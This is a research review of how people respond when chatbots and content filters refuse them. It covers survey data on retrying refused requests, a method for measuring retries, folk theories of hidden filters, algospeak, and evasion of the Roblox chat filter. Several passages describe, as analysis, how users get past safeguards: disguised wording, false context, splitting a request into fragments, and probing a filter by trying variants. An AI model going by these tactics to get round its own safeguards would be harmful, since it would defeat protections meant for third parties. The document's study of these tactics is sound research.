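A survey can cover all the services a person uses. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, using a sample designed to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They then analysed the answers of 906 people who used chatbots at least once a week.

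The study reports answers from 834 people on whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task. Of these, 483 (57.9%) had never had a refusal, and the other 351 remembered at least one. Among those who remembered a refusal, 231 had tried to get the refused output anyway, which is 66% of that group and 28% of all 834.

| Group | People | Share who had tried to get refused output |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users in the analysis | 906 | 25% |
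| Those with a reported answer about refusals | 834 | 28% |
| Those who remembered a refusal | 351 | 66% |

The 25% figure is the better guide to how many regular users have ever done this. The 66% figure comes closer to measuring what the claim predicts, because only people who have had a request refused can react to a refusal.

Their reasons were evenly spread. Of the 231, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities or limits, 121 did it for fun and 120 wanted the information. About 100 people gave more than one reason. The people who wanted the information fit the claim best, and they make up 13% of all weekly users and 34% of those who remembered a refusal. One respondent was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Another clearly described a false refusal, saying that the chatbot had "interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong".

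Grosse and Ebert call all of this jailbreaking, though they doubt that the word suits most cases and suggest that many people were just exploring a new technology. They asked whether people had ever "tried to make your CA output something it intentionally refused to at first" ("CA" stands for conversational agent). Someone who explained an innocent purpose would say yes, and so would someone who pressed the button again or invented a false identity. The answer therefore measures persistence, which includes honest clarification as well as evasion. The answer options were also crude, with nothing between "once" and "frequently" for someone who had tried twice.

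The survey didn't cover whether the attempt worked or whether the original request was harmless. Only people who remembered a refusal were asked the question, so there is no comparison group. People may remember the refusals they fought and forget the ones they accepted, which would inflate the 66% figure.

This figure can be consistent with Kireyev's finding that only 14% of refused conversations continued, because the survey counts people who have ever tried, while the logs count what happened after each refusal. If people retried after only 10% of refusals, 65% of those who had met ten refusals would have tried at least once. But repeated refusals can't explain the whole gap, since more than half of the refused respondents remembered only one. Retries in new conversations, selective memory and differences between the two groups of users could account for some of the rest.

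### A recipe for measuring retries

A developer with its own logs can avoid many of these problems by recording five things about each case. The developer also needs a comparison group of similar requests that the chatbot answered. When the model itself refuses, Kireyev's method can supply this group, and labelling the replies costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. When a classifier blocks requests, the developer could compare those that scored just above the threshold with those just below it, which should be nearly alike.

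1. **The refusal.** The developer needs a fixed rule for what counts. *WildGuard* includes direct refusals, replies that steer away from the request, and replies that help with one part but decline another. It excludes replies that merely correct a false assumption, such as explaining that a fictional character has no social security number. The choice of rule and method can matter more than the choice of model. Liu and colleagues, who grouped replies by similarity, found that refusals made up less than 3% of their samples from LMSYS and WildChat, while Kireyev's labels put the rate for individual models between 2% and 22%. Classifier blocks and fallbacks should have their own labels, because users can respond to them differently.

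2. **The retry.** This means another attempt at the same task within a set period, such as a day, including attempts in new conversations. The developer should divide the number of refusals followed by a retry by the number of all refusals, so that people who left remain in the calculation. Three retries of one request count as one refusal with a retry, or a few stubborn users will dominate the result.

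3. **The change of wording.** Labellers can sort retries into unchanged, honestly clarified, disguised, given a false context, split into fragments, and impossible to tell. The last category will be large, because a log rarely shows whether a stated profession is true. A language model can help, but people need to check its work. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to sort messages in full conversations into six categories, it agreed with the human labels only 49% of the time. Newer models should do better, but a developer can test that on a few hundred messages before relying on them.

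4. **Success.** Someone has to read the later replies to see whether the user got what the chatbot had refused. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) shows why. Its researchers looked for coding conversations in which a model refused and then produced code. For the two largest categories of refusal, a language model picked out 128 likely cases, and two researchers who read them confirmed only 51. In total they confirmed 112 cases among 1,859 conversations, but this 6% isn't a general success rate, because the researchers had selected conversations whose prompts had previously produced code. They also counted any code that followed a refusal as circumvention, even though some of the refusals were due to an incomplete request, which a user could fix honestly. A developer should record success separately for each kind of change, with unchanged retries as the baseline. If 30% of unchanged retries succeed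 and 35% of disguised ones do, disguise has added little.

5. **Whether the request was harmless.** Two reviewers can label the original requests as they would in a count of false blocks, but they shouldn't see what the user did next, since a disguised retry makes an innocent question look suspicious. In an invented example, they judge 600 of 1,000 refused requests harmless, and users followed 12 of those 600 refusals with evasion. The rate is 2%. If users tried the same tactics after 0.5% of comparable harmless requests that the chatbot answered, the false refusals would account for about 1.5 percentage points. A count that skipped this review would mix those 12 people with everyone who had good reason to expect a refusal.

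## How users guess what a hidden filter reacts to

Someone who changes a word after a refusal has some idea of what the safeguard was reacting to. Researchers call this a folk theory, an informal explanation of how a hidden system works. A log can show which word the person changed, but not why they picked it. A person who thinks that a chatbot refuses everything about viruses will probably take the question elsewhere, while one who blames a single word will probably replace it. So what users learn from a false refusal depends partly on how they explain it.

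Experts also have to guess what a hidden filter reacts to. In tests for *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, and the researchers had to infer the reason from the pattern. The model scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on the 14 puzzles it answered, several of which were among the hardest, so difficulty wasn't the cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem, which ruled out a fault in the test software. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in a formal style but accepted some written as prose. The researchers concluded that the filter was reacting to the text of the puzzles and that framing mattered. They had hundreds of attempts and several models to compare, while a user with one blocked question has very little evidence.

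### From a surprise to a working theory

Much of the early research was about social media feeds, where an algorithm chooses which posts people see. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their feeds, and found ten folk theories about how the feeds worked. Users who saw an interface with visible hints about the automation quickly developed theories and made plans based on them. But folk theories are often inaccurate, according to Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works*.

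For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, most of them probably students, about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. One student wanted friends in India to see photos of life in America, but the photos got little attention. While searching for a football tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, started using them, and got a better response. The student came to believe that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post. This may be wrong, but DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" if it helps the person reach a goal.

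Other people influence the guess later. A second participant suspected that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, watched what happened after liking and commenting, and talked to friends. The participant was convinced when a partner said the same thing, although the partner had got it from a Reddit post. About 89% of the participants relied on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with outside information.

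DeVito and colleagues judged that 61% of participants would readily change their theories, while 29% held on to theirs even when the interviewer challenged them. The second group relied mainly on their own observations and were little influenced by outside sources. If the same is true of chatbots, which people often use alone, some users may become very confident in their theory of a filter after a few refusals.

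A filter also gives people less evidence of how it works than a feed does. A feed changes every time someone opens it, but many users notice a filter only when it stops them. They still form theories about it. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced content moderation and found that users formed folk theories about how it worked and that it affected how they felt about the platform. West argues that moderation should educate users rather than punish them.

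### Guessing at the platform's motives

Users form theories about how a filter works, such as which words set it off, and about what the company is trying to do. False positives seem to produce both kinds. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people from marginalised groups, mostly ethnic, sexual or gender minorities. Each had lost a post or an account in the previous year for reasons they disagreed with, and all of them had developed a theory about it.

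Facebook removed a transgender man's photos of his surgery results as nudity, even though its rules specifically allow such photos. He concluded that the software couldn't tell permitted photos from forbidden ones. After Instagram removed a woman's swimsuit photo, she noticed that advertisers' photos of models in swimsuits stayed up. She guessed that the platform removes such photos unless they are paid advertising.

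Mayworm and colleagues call a user's understanding of what a platform is for and what it should do its "platform spirit". They found that this understanding shapes users' folk theories and is shaped by them. A person who thinks a company is biased will tend to attribute the next removal to bias. That explanation then confirms their low opinion of the company, which could make unrelated errors look like a policy.

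The participants generally trusted their theories more than the published rules. They most commonly avoided words connected with their identity or replaced them with slang, abbreviations and misspellings. Others posted less or left. The man with the surgery photos stopped posting them, so the filter's mistake had the same effect as a ban. Another participant pointed out that the substitute words confused some of the people they were meant for.

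This is fairly direct evidence for part of the claim, because people who thought they had followed the rules worked out a likely trigger and changed their language to avoid it. But Mayworm and colleagues recruited only people who disagreed with a removal, so the interviews can't show how often false positives lead people to disguise their language. The researchers also didn't independently check whether each removal was a mistake.

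In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and had ten Arab annotators assess each one. About 60% of the annotators saw no violation of Facebook's standards. The annotators were not neutral, since they came from the community that felt mistreated, and users had chosen which posts to submit, but many of the deletions were still at least debatable. During the 2021 fighting, some Arab users had responded to what they saw as censorship by changing how they wrote, believing that machines would be unable to read it.

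### Algospeak

Algospeak is the substitute words and spellings people use to keep automated moderation from recognising a topic. One of the first large studies of it looked at harmful content. Instagram had blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags. These spellings became more complex over time, and communities that used them showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders.

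The increase doesn't prove the restrictions made anyone more extreme. Committed members were probably more willing than casual ones to follow a tag to a new spelling, which would make the new communities look more active even if no individual had changed. The study is better evidence that users can work out which tags a platform restricts and keep adjusting. A blocked search makes this easy because the user can see exactly which tag is restricted.

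People with harmless content also disguise words to get past filters. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used algospeak to avoid moderation they considered unjustified while still letting their audience find them. The creators complained that the moderation ignored context, made random and inaccurate decisions, and was biased against marginalised communities. One word they disguised was the name of a sexual orientation.

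The creators largely anticipated how the algorithm would react to a video, so they could disguise a word before anything had happened to them. Other people's false positives alone can prompt this. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* mentions TikTok users who reported in 2021 that having "Black" in a profile would get their content flagged as inappropriate. Someone who read this might alter the word at once, and a study that looks only at what users do after their own content is refused would miss them.

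Disguise has a cost, though, because the intended readers still have to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure the trade-off. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one with seven strategies at five levels of intensity, which gave 700 versions. Seven language models then had two jobs: to say whether each version was misinformation, and to recover the original words. For each strategy, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

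share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))).

One curve describes the share of sentences that escape detection, and another describes the share that the model can still decode. In both, x is roughly the number of altered words, x₀ is the number at which the share reaches one half, and k sets how steeply the curve rises or falls.

Half of the sentences escaped detection by GPT-4o-mini after 2.7 words were replaced with unrelated code words, but the model's success rate at decoding those words fell below one half after only 0.85 replacements. The model could usually decode altered spellings, and it still flagged more than 80% of those sentences at the highest level. The two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for whole sentences and the second is for single words, and a reader can miss a word but still understand the sentence. The experiment also had no human readers.

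The code-word result suggests why algospeak is a group activity. A code that gets past the filter is likely to confuse outsiders, so it works only among people who already know it. Fillies and colleagues expect groups with more shared knowledge to tolerate heavier disguise. This gives users a reason to teach one another, at least on social media. Someone who disguises a request to a chatbot has no human audience, but the model must still be able to interpret the request well enough to answer it.

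### Filter feedback on Roblox

Roblox is an online game platform popular with children. Its chat filter replaces the parts of a message that it flags as unsafe with a row of symbols. This feedback is unusually detailed, because players can see roughly what triggered the filter. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded public chat in four games and extracted 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 players. The filter had masked part of 88,273 messages, or about 4.3%.

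To see how players reacted, the researchers chose 94 who each had at least seven masked messages and closely read 12,612 messages, stopping when they no longer found new techniques. These players reworded, respelled or abbreviated what the filter had masked, or spread it over several messages. Some probed the filter by trying one variant after another, and one of them commented on the masking while doing so. Kaushik and colleagues describe a cycle in which players gradually refined their methods.

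The researchers wanted to know how people get harmful messages past the filter, so they selected players who were likely to break the rules. The study therefore shows that players learn from feedback, but not that they learn from false positives. A child who had one innocent message masked and then carried on playing could not be in the sample. The 94 players were also very talkative, averaging 134 messages each in the analysis, compared with 19 for all players in the recordings.

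The same kind of data could test the claim more directly. Reviewers would judge whether each player's first masked message was harmless, without seeing what came next, and then compare the later messages of players who were first masked by mistake with those of players who were first masked correctly. Because players may refine a method without getting better at evasion, reviewers would also need to record how often each change got through, which this study did not measure.

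### When users test together

People with the same problem can pool their results. Users of companion chatbots compare notes on Reddit about what the filter allows, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). TikTok creators do this on a larger scale. *Shadow Bans, Dopamine Hits, and Viral Videos* (The Markup, 2021) describes a forum with thousands of comments about shadowbanning, where a platform supposedly limits the reach of a user's posts without telling them. *Shadowbanning* (University of Michigan School of Information) describes users who test each other's suspicions and report back.

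The most organised example comes from fans of Chinese and Korean pop stars, who coordinate their activity to push their idols up trending lists and music charts, not to get past a safeguard. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a two-year study of 43 leading fans from 12 fan clubs in China. These leaders develop and test theories about how the rankings work, then give instructions to far larger groups of ordinary fans, who follow them without deciding on the strategy. At least some of the tactics worked well enough for companies to respond. The social platform Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list in 2020, and the Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays in 2023.

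A fan who follows instructions doesn't have to understand the algorithm or run any tests. The same could be true of someone evading a filter. If so, a few persistent testers would matter more than the number of people the filter wrongly blocks. But fans can see on a public chart whether they succeeded. People who suspect a shadowban have no signal as clear, and cooperation may not help them much. In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied eight marginalised creators who worked together across platforms to limit the effects of shadowbanning, and found that this did not remove the uncertainty.

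### Does a wrong theory still teach probing?

Some folk theories turn out to be right. Mayworm and colleagues interviewed one participant whose topless selfie Instagram had removed, and who believed that the nudity policy discriminated against transgender and nonbinary people. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, later overturned the removal of posts by two similar users and recommended changing the policy. Users who suspected Facebook of filtering particular Arabic words were also partly right. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had been removing posts that contained the word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", and said that it had lifted the blanket ban.

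Users cannot check many of their other theories. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that people often use "the algorithm" to refer to two separate systems, one that recommends videos and one that moderates them. If few people watch a video, the moderation system may have flagged it for breaking a rule, or the recommender may have predicted that it would not interest viewers. One of Mayworm and colleagues' participants suspected that Facebook was hiding political posts and asked friends to like them. Few did, which the participant took as a vague sign of suppression, but the friends may just not have bothered. Cameron Hickey, a researcher quoted by The Markup, was sure that platforms shadowban people but said of proving it, "We don't know."

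With chatbots, a wrong theory can survive because refusals are partly random. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 70% of the time, however the user words it. If a user who believes in a certain rewording tries it after five separate refusals, the chance that it seems to work at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. To find out that the rewording does nothing, the user would have to resend some requests unchanged and compare the results. Even if it did help a little, raising the success rate from 30% to 35%, the user would need about 1,400 attempts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

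A classifier normally makes the same decision each time it sees the same text, so if one small edit turns a block into an answer, and nothing else has changed, the edit mattered. People may therefore form more accurate theories about classifiers than about a model's own refusals, which can vary between identical attempts.

A false theory will not help much on another service, but the person has still practised responding to a refusal by trying variations and watching the results. DeVito (2021) points out that users have to re-evaluate their theories as platforms change, and that one success doesn't guarantee the next. If any skill lasts, it may be this habit of testing rather than a particular trick. But a wrong theory can also lead someone to drop a subject that the filter would have allowed, and then they don't test at all. These studies did not follow people with right and wrong theories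 to a second filter, so it remains a guess that both groups would test more than before.

### Drawing out a theory by interview, diary and prediction

An interviewer can start with a recent block that surprised the person, then ask what they think caused it, how they know and what they did next. DeVito and colleagues wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. They then offered cards with factors from earlier research. People with flexible theories used these extra cards, while one participant with a rigid theory rejected them all. The interviewers never said whether a theory was correct. The extra cards can suggest factors the participant hadn't considered, so the researcher should record the first arrangement before showing them.

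Interviews are slow, and some people can't easily put a theory into words. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) asked for metaphors instead. They collected metaphors from 3,375 people in their first study, then used a statistical method in the second to group them into underlying theories about Facebook and Twitter.

People who have found a wording that works may also forget what they believed before. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues reduced this problem in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* by surveying 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal. A diary, which Kojah and colleagues used with their eight creators, can capture beliefs even sooner. In a chatbot study, users would write in the diary straight after a block, noting the suspected cause, how sure they are and what they plan to try. After the next attempt, they would add what happened and whether they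 had changed their mind. Keeping a diary may itself encourage people to theorise, so a comparison group should record only the number of blocks.

Neither method shows whether a theory is right. To test this, the researcher can show participants harmless requests and ask which ones the filter will block, then run them. If the filter blocks 20 of 40 requests, a person who guesses at random will get about 20 right, and has only about a 2% chance of getting 27 or more.

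A high score can still mislead, because someone who knew only that Fable 5 blocked biology and not mathematics at launch could do very well without knowing how to get a biology question answered. Researchers would do better to show participants pairs of requests on the same topic, one of which the filter blocks, and ask what makes the difference. The researcher then changes only the feature that the participant named and runs the request again. If this reverses the filter's decision more often than changing some other feature does, the participant has probably found a real trigger. Participants should not see these results, or the study will teach them how to evade the filter.

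## What repeated false alarms do to people

A person can form a theory about a filter after a single block, but other effects build up only with repetition, and not all of them push people towards evasion. Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, until people hardly notice it. With effort, the person notices the demand but decides that meeting it is too much work. Security fatigue is weariness with security demands in general, which leads people to avoid or ignore them. Distrust is the belief that a particular alarm is usually wrong. People often call all four "alarm fatigue", which obscures the fact that someone who resents the time a signal takes has a very good reason to learn a way round it, while someone who no longer notices it has none.

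### Warnings that people stop seeing

When a web browser flags a site as possibly dangerous, it shows a full-page warning, which the user can usually click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how often people did so across 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
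|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that impersonates another) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore browser security warnings. In the field, most people heeded five of the six warnings studied. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity. The cause may be an attack or a badly configured server. Malware and phishing warnings, by contrast, came from a list that was almost never wrong.

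Part of the gap between the two browsers comes from how they handled repeat visits. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome warned every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times, which would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users bypass warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out warnings that people might well have heeded. This omission could explain up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers.

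The comparison within Chrome avoids these problems. The most common certificate error made up 56% of the total, and people clicked through it 82% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through those warnings 57% of the time, half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. But they couldn't tell from their data which warnings were false, so a quick click might be a habit or a correct judgement about a familiar site. Apart from repetition, a warning's design also affects how people respond. When Google later redesigned the certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

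Brain scans give more direct evidence of habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day they saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed each time, with a symbol, a red background or an animation.

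Attention fell over the week. Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The changing warnings held attention better. Some of the pictures were new each day, which let the researchers distinguish habituation from tiredness.

People who pay less attention to a warning may still obey it, and few people see 160 warnings a day, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had checked that the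 students knew all four. Students saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third included a risky permission.

At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and 76% among those who saw a changing one. In the study's statistical model, each warning a student had already seen cut the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. Over 71 warnings, roughly the number a student saw in three weeks, the odds fell from about 8 to 1 to 1.2 to 1 with the fixed design. A break of at least a day roughly doubled the odds of rejecting a risky app, though that estimate is imprecise.

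The apps were all safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm. Some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter, which would be distrust rather than habituation. But students were randomly assigned to a design and neither group came to harm, so the 21-point difference between the groups at the end is due to the warning's appearance. The 11-point drop among students who saw the changing design could have several causes, including distrust and impatience to finish the task.

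Even a correct warning loses its effect once people have seen it often enough to habituate to it, so cutting false positives helps mainly by making warnings rarer.

### The cost of complying

Some people read the warning, understand it and still ignore it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that this is often rational. Suppose that some advice reduces a person's yearly chance of harm by Δp, and that the harm would cost them H. Then following it is worthwhile only if

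cost of following the advice < Δp × H.

Herley imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim ten hours. Even advice that prevented every case would have to take each user less than one second a day, because

10 hours / (365 × 100) ≈ 0.99 seconds.

Herley put yearly phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or about 33 cents per internet user. At the minimum wage, that was equal to less than three minutes of a user's time a year, so any precaution that took longer would waste more time than the attack. Even three minutes was often too much, because banks usually refunded the victims. Herley also found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm.

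The argument doesn't show that users make this calculation, only that it would justify what they do. It also relies on averages, and a person with far more to lose should take more care. But it applies even more strongly to a chatbot's safeguard, because the advice Herley criticises at least aims to protect the person who follows it, while a filter against biological weapons mostly protects other people. A biologist who accepts a false refusal bears the whole burden and gets a share of the benefit too small to notice. A biologist who doesn't try to get round the filter probably either has a reason other than self-interest, such as believing the filter is legitimate, or finds evasion too much trouble.

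People do put up with some burden of this kind. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules, and found that the decision depended heavily on the burdens and benefits to the employee. They concluded that people comply up to a point and then comply less. The compliance budget is the limited effort that people will put into following rules before they start to work around them.

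Demands on the budget add up, so the rule that a person breaks may not be the one that used it up. Someone who has spent the morning resetting passwords may refuse a two-minute check in the afternoon that they would have accepted the day before. A chatbot user might accept three false refusals but respond to the fourth by disguising the request, even if the fourth refusal was the most reasonable. Seventeen interviews can't show how big the budget is or how quickly it refills, so it is better treated as a way of thinking about effort than as a measured quantity.

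In a larger study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 had found security measures blocking their work, and 43 said they had resorted to unofficial practices in response. Slow IT support had also led 38 employees to find their own solutions, and one described a new colleague who waited about four months for access to some systems.

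Kirlappos and colleagues call the result "shadow security", meaning unofficial measures employees devise when official ones don't fit their work. Many employees still tried to be careful in their own way, although they didn't always understand the risks. Managers tolerated these measures or joined in, because they too cared more about getting the work done. At least one employee had learned a workaround from someone else. Eight employees said the company seemed to ignore the problems they reported, which left them little reason to use the official route.

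This is close to what the claim predicts for chatbots. The interviews can't show how common such workarounds are, because the participants were volunteers who had answered a company newsletter. They also don't show how many workarounds followed a false positive rather than a slow or badly designed rule. But the company's experience suggests that users can start evading a safeguard without becoming hostile, and that they may still believe in its purpose.

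*Comply or die is dead*, which analyses interviews with 126 employees, identifies conflict with productive work as the main reason for breaking security rules. Kirlappos and colleagues also argue that employees frustrated by this friction come to discount everything the security department tells them, including rules that take almost no effort to follow. Nineteen employees said they behaved securely because a measure took little effort or was part of something they already had to do.

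### When people are tired of security

Stanton, Theofanos and their co-authors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed 40 people about their computer use and views on security. They hadn't planned to ask about security fatigue, but more than half of the participants brought up weariness in some form. One participant, quoted in NIST's *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016), said of security warnings, "I don't pay any attention to those things anymore". Others doubted that anyone would bother to attack them, or thought that protecting their data was their bank's job.

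The researchers trace this to decision fatigue, which sets in when people have to make more choices than they can manage. Tired people put off decisions, act on impulse or take the easiest option. Unlike people who have exhausted their compliance budget, they may no longer be weighing up a particular rule at all. They feel they have lost control and that nothing they do will help.

Fatigue could make evasion less likely, because inventing and testing a way around a filter takes energy, and a tired user may just close the window. But if someone else has already posted a method that works, using it may be the easiest option. If this is right, most tired users who evade filters would be copying a method rather than inventing one.

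The evidence for this is thin. The participants mostly complained about passwords and general warnings, and a password prompt isn't a false alarm. The study also had no comparison group and didn't record what people did. It suggests that people get tired of security, but it can't show that ten false refusals would tire them more than ten correct ones.

### Crying wolf

How much people distrust an alarm depends on how often it has been wrong. In the fable, the villagers hear the boy's last cry but ignore it because they have learned that he is usually lying. The effect is easy to produce in a laboratory. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the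 alarm's reliability, so they answered the least reliable alarm about a quarter of the time.

Hospital alarms can be much less reliable than that. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at work. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the clinical alarms required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more such alarms in the previous two hours. They may have distrusted the alarms or become habituated to them, but nurses whose patients set off many alarms may also have been busier.

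Air traffic controllers seem to cope better. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning that aircraft were getting too close to each other, and 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers can check an alert against their own screens, and they had often begun to deal with the problem before it sounded.

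The findings on tornado warnings conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher share of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents' beliefs about the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate and didn't predict what they did. In a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's actual rate and protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

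If residents don't know how often their local warnings are wrong, conscious distrust doesn't explain the extra deaths well. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as housing. False alarms probably do the most damage when people hear them often, get quick feedback and have no independent way to check. Those conditions applied to the students in the laboratory, but they don't apply to a family that hears a few tornado warnings a year.

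### Why a block differs from a warning

Habituation research applies only partly to chatbots, because a person can ignore a warning and carry on, but ignoring a refusal doesn't produce an answer. A user who has stopped reading refusals still has to reword the request, go elsewhere or give up.

Habituation could still affect what the user notices. Someone who has seen the same refusal thirty times may skip the sentence that explains how to appeal, or may not realise that this refusal, unlike the others, is justified. Retrying can also become a reflex. The blank messages that Kireyev found after GPT-3.5's refusals resemble the fast clicks on Chrome's certificate warning, although the logs don't record what those users had read. Fallback, where a weaker model answers instead, is the closest match to a browser warning because the user still gets an answer. After enough notices, a biologist might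 stop noticing that the answer came from a weaker model and rely on it too much.

People can also come to distrust a chatbot's refusals faster than a tornado siren. A family that hears a siren doesn't know whether a tornado is coming, so the siren's record is useful evidence. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the person who asked already knows what they meant to do with the answer, so they can call even the first refusal a mistake. They may be wrong about the danger, since an innocent person can ask for information that would help a murderer.

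The effort account needs the fewest changes, because it already concerns obstacles to getting something done. In an invented example, a filter wrongly blocks a researcher, who can request a review or disguise the question. A review takes ten minutes and always succeeds. A disguise takes one minute and works three times in ten, so the researcher would need 3.3 minutes on average to get through. With one block a month, disguising the question would save less than seven minutes, and few people would bother to learn how. With 60 blocks a month, reviews would take ten hours and disguises three hours and twenty minutes. If a review took only two minutes, requesting one would be quicker at any number of blocks.

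So the effort account predicts that frustrated users will choose whatever takes the least effort, which may be a competitor's chatbot or the weaker model's answer rather than evasion. Making the filter impossible to get round may not solve the problem. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls may prevent workarounds but can still alienate people and harden their resistance to other rules.

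### An experiment with repeated refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react when a chatbot refuses more than once. They recruited 599 adults in the United States in February 2026, and each read 18 questions with a chatbot's replies. The chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions. In half of the groups that saw refusals, it gave a short reason for refusing. Half of the remaining replies were correct, and the other half were plausible but false.

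After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the refusals:

| Refusals out of 18 | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, the gain was 0.18 points, which could easily be due to chance. Participants preferred even false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

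The column without reasons is weak evidence that frequency makes no difference, because a rating of 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1 had little room to fall. Ratings of the chatbot as a whole were well above the bottom of the scale, but they didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave higher ratings to the chatbot that never refused. Four refusals in a session that typically lasted under 17 minutes may be too few to change most people's opinion of a product.

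The reasons may have become less effective because they were repeated. There were only two, one about insufficient information and one about conflicting information, so participants who got two refusals saw each reason once, and those who got four saw each twice. A reason could have looked like stock text the second time. Anderson and colleagues' participants similarly responded less to a warning they had already seen. The experiment can't separate this effect from irritation at getting more refusals. Nahar and colleagues would have needed another group that got four refusals with four different reasons.

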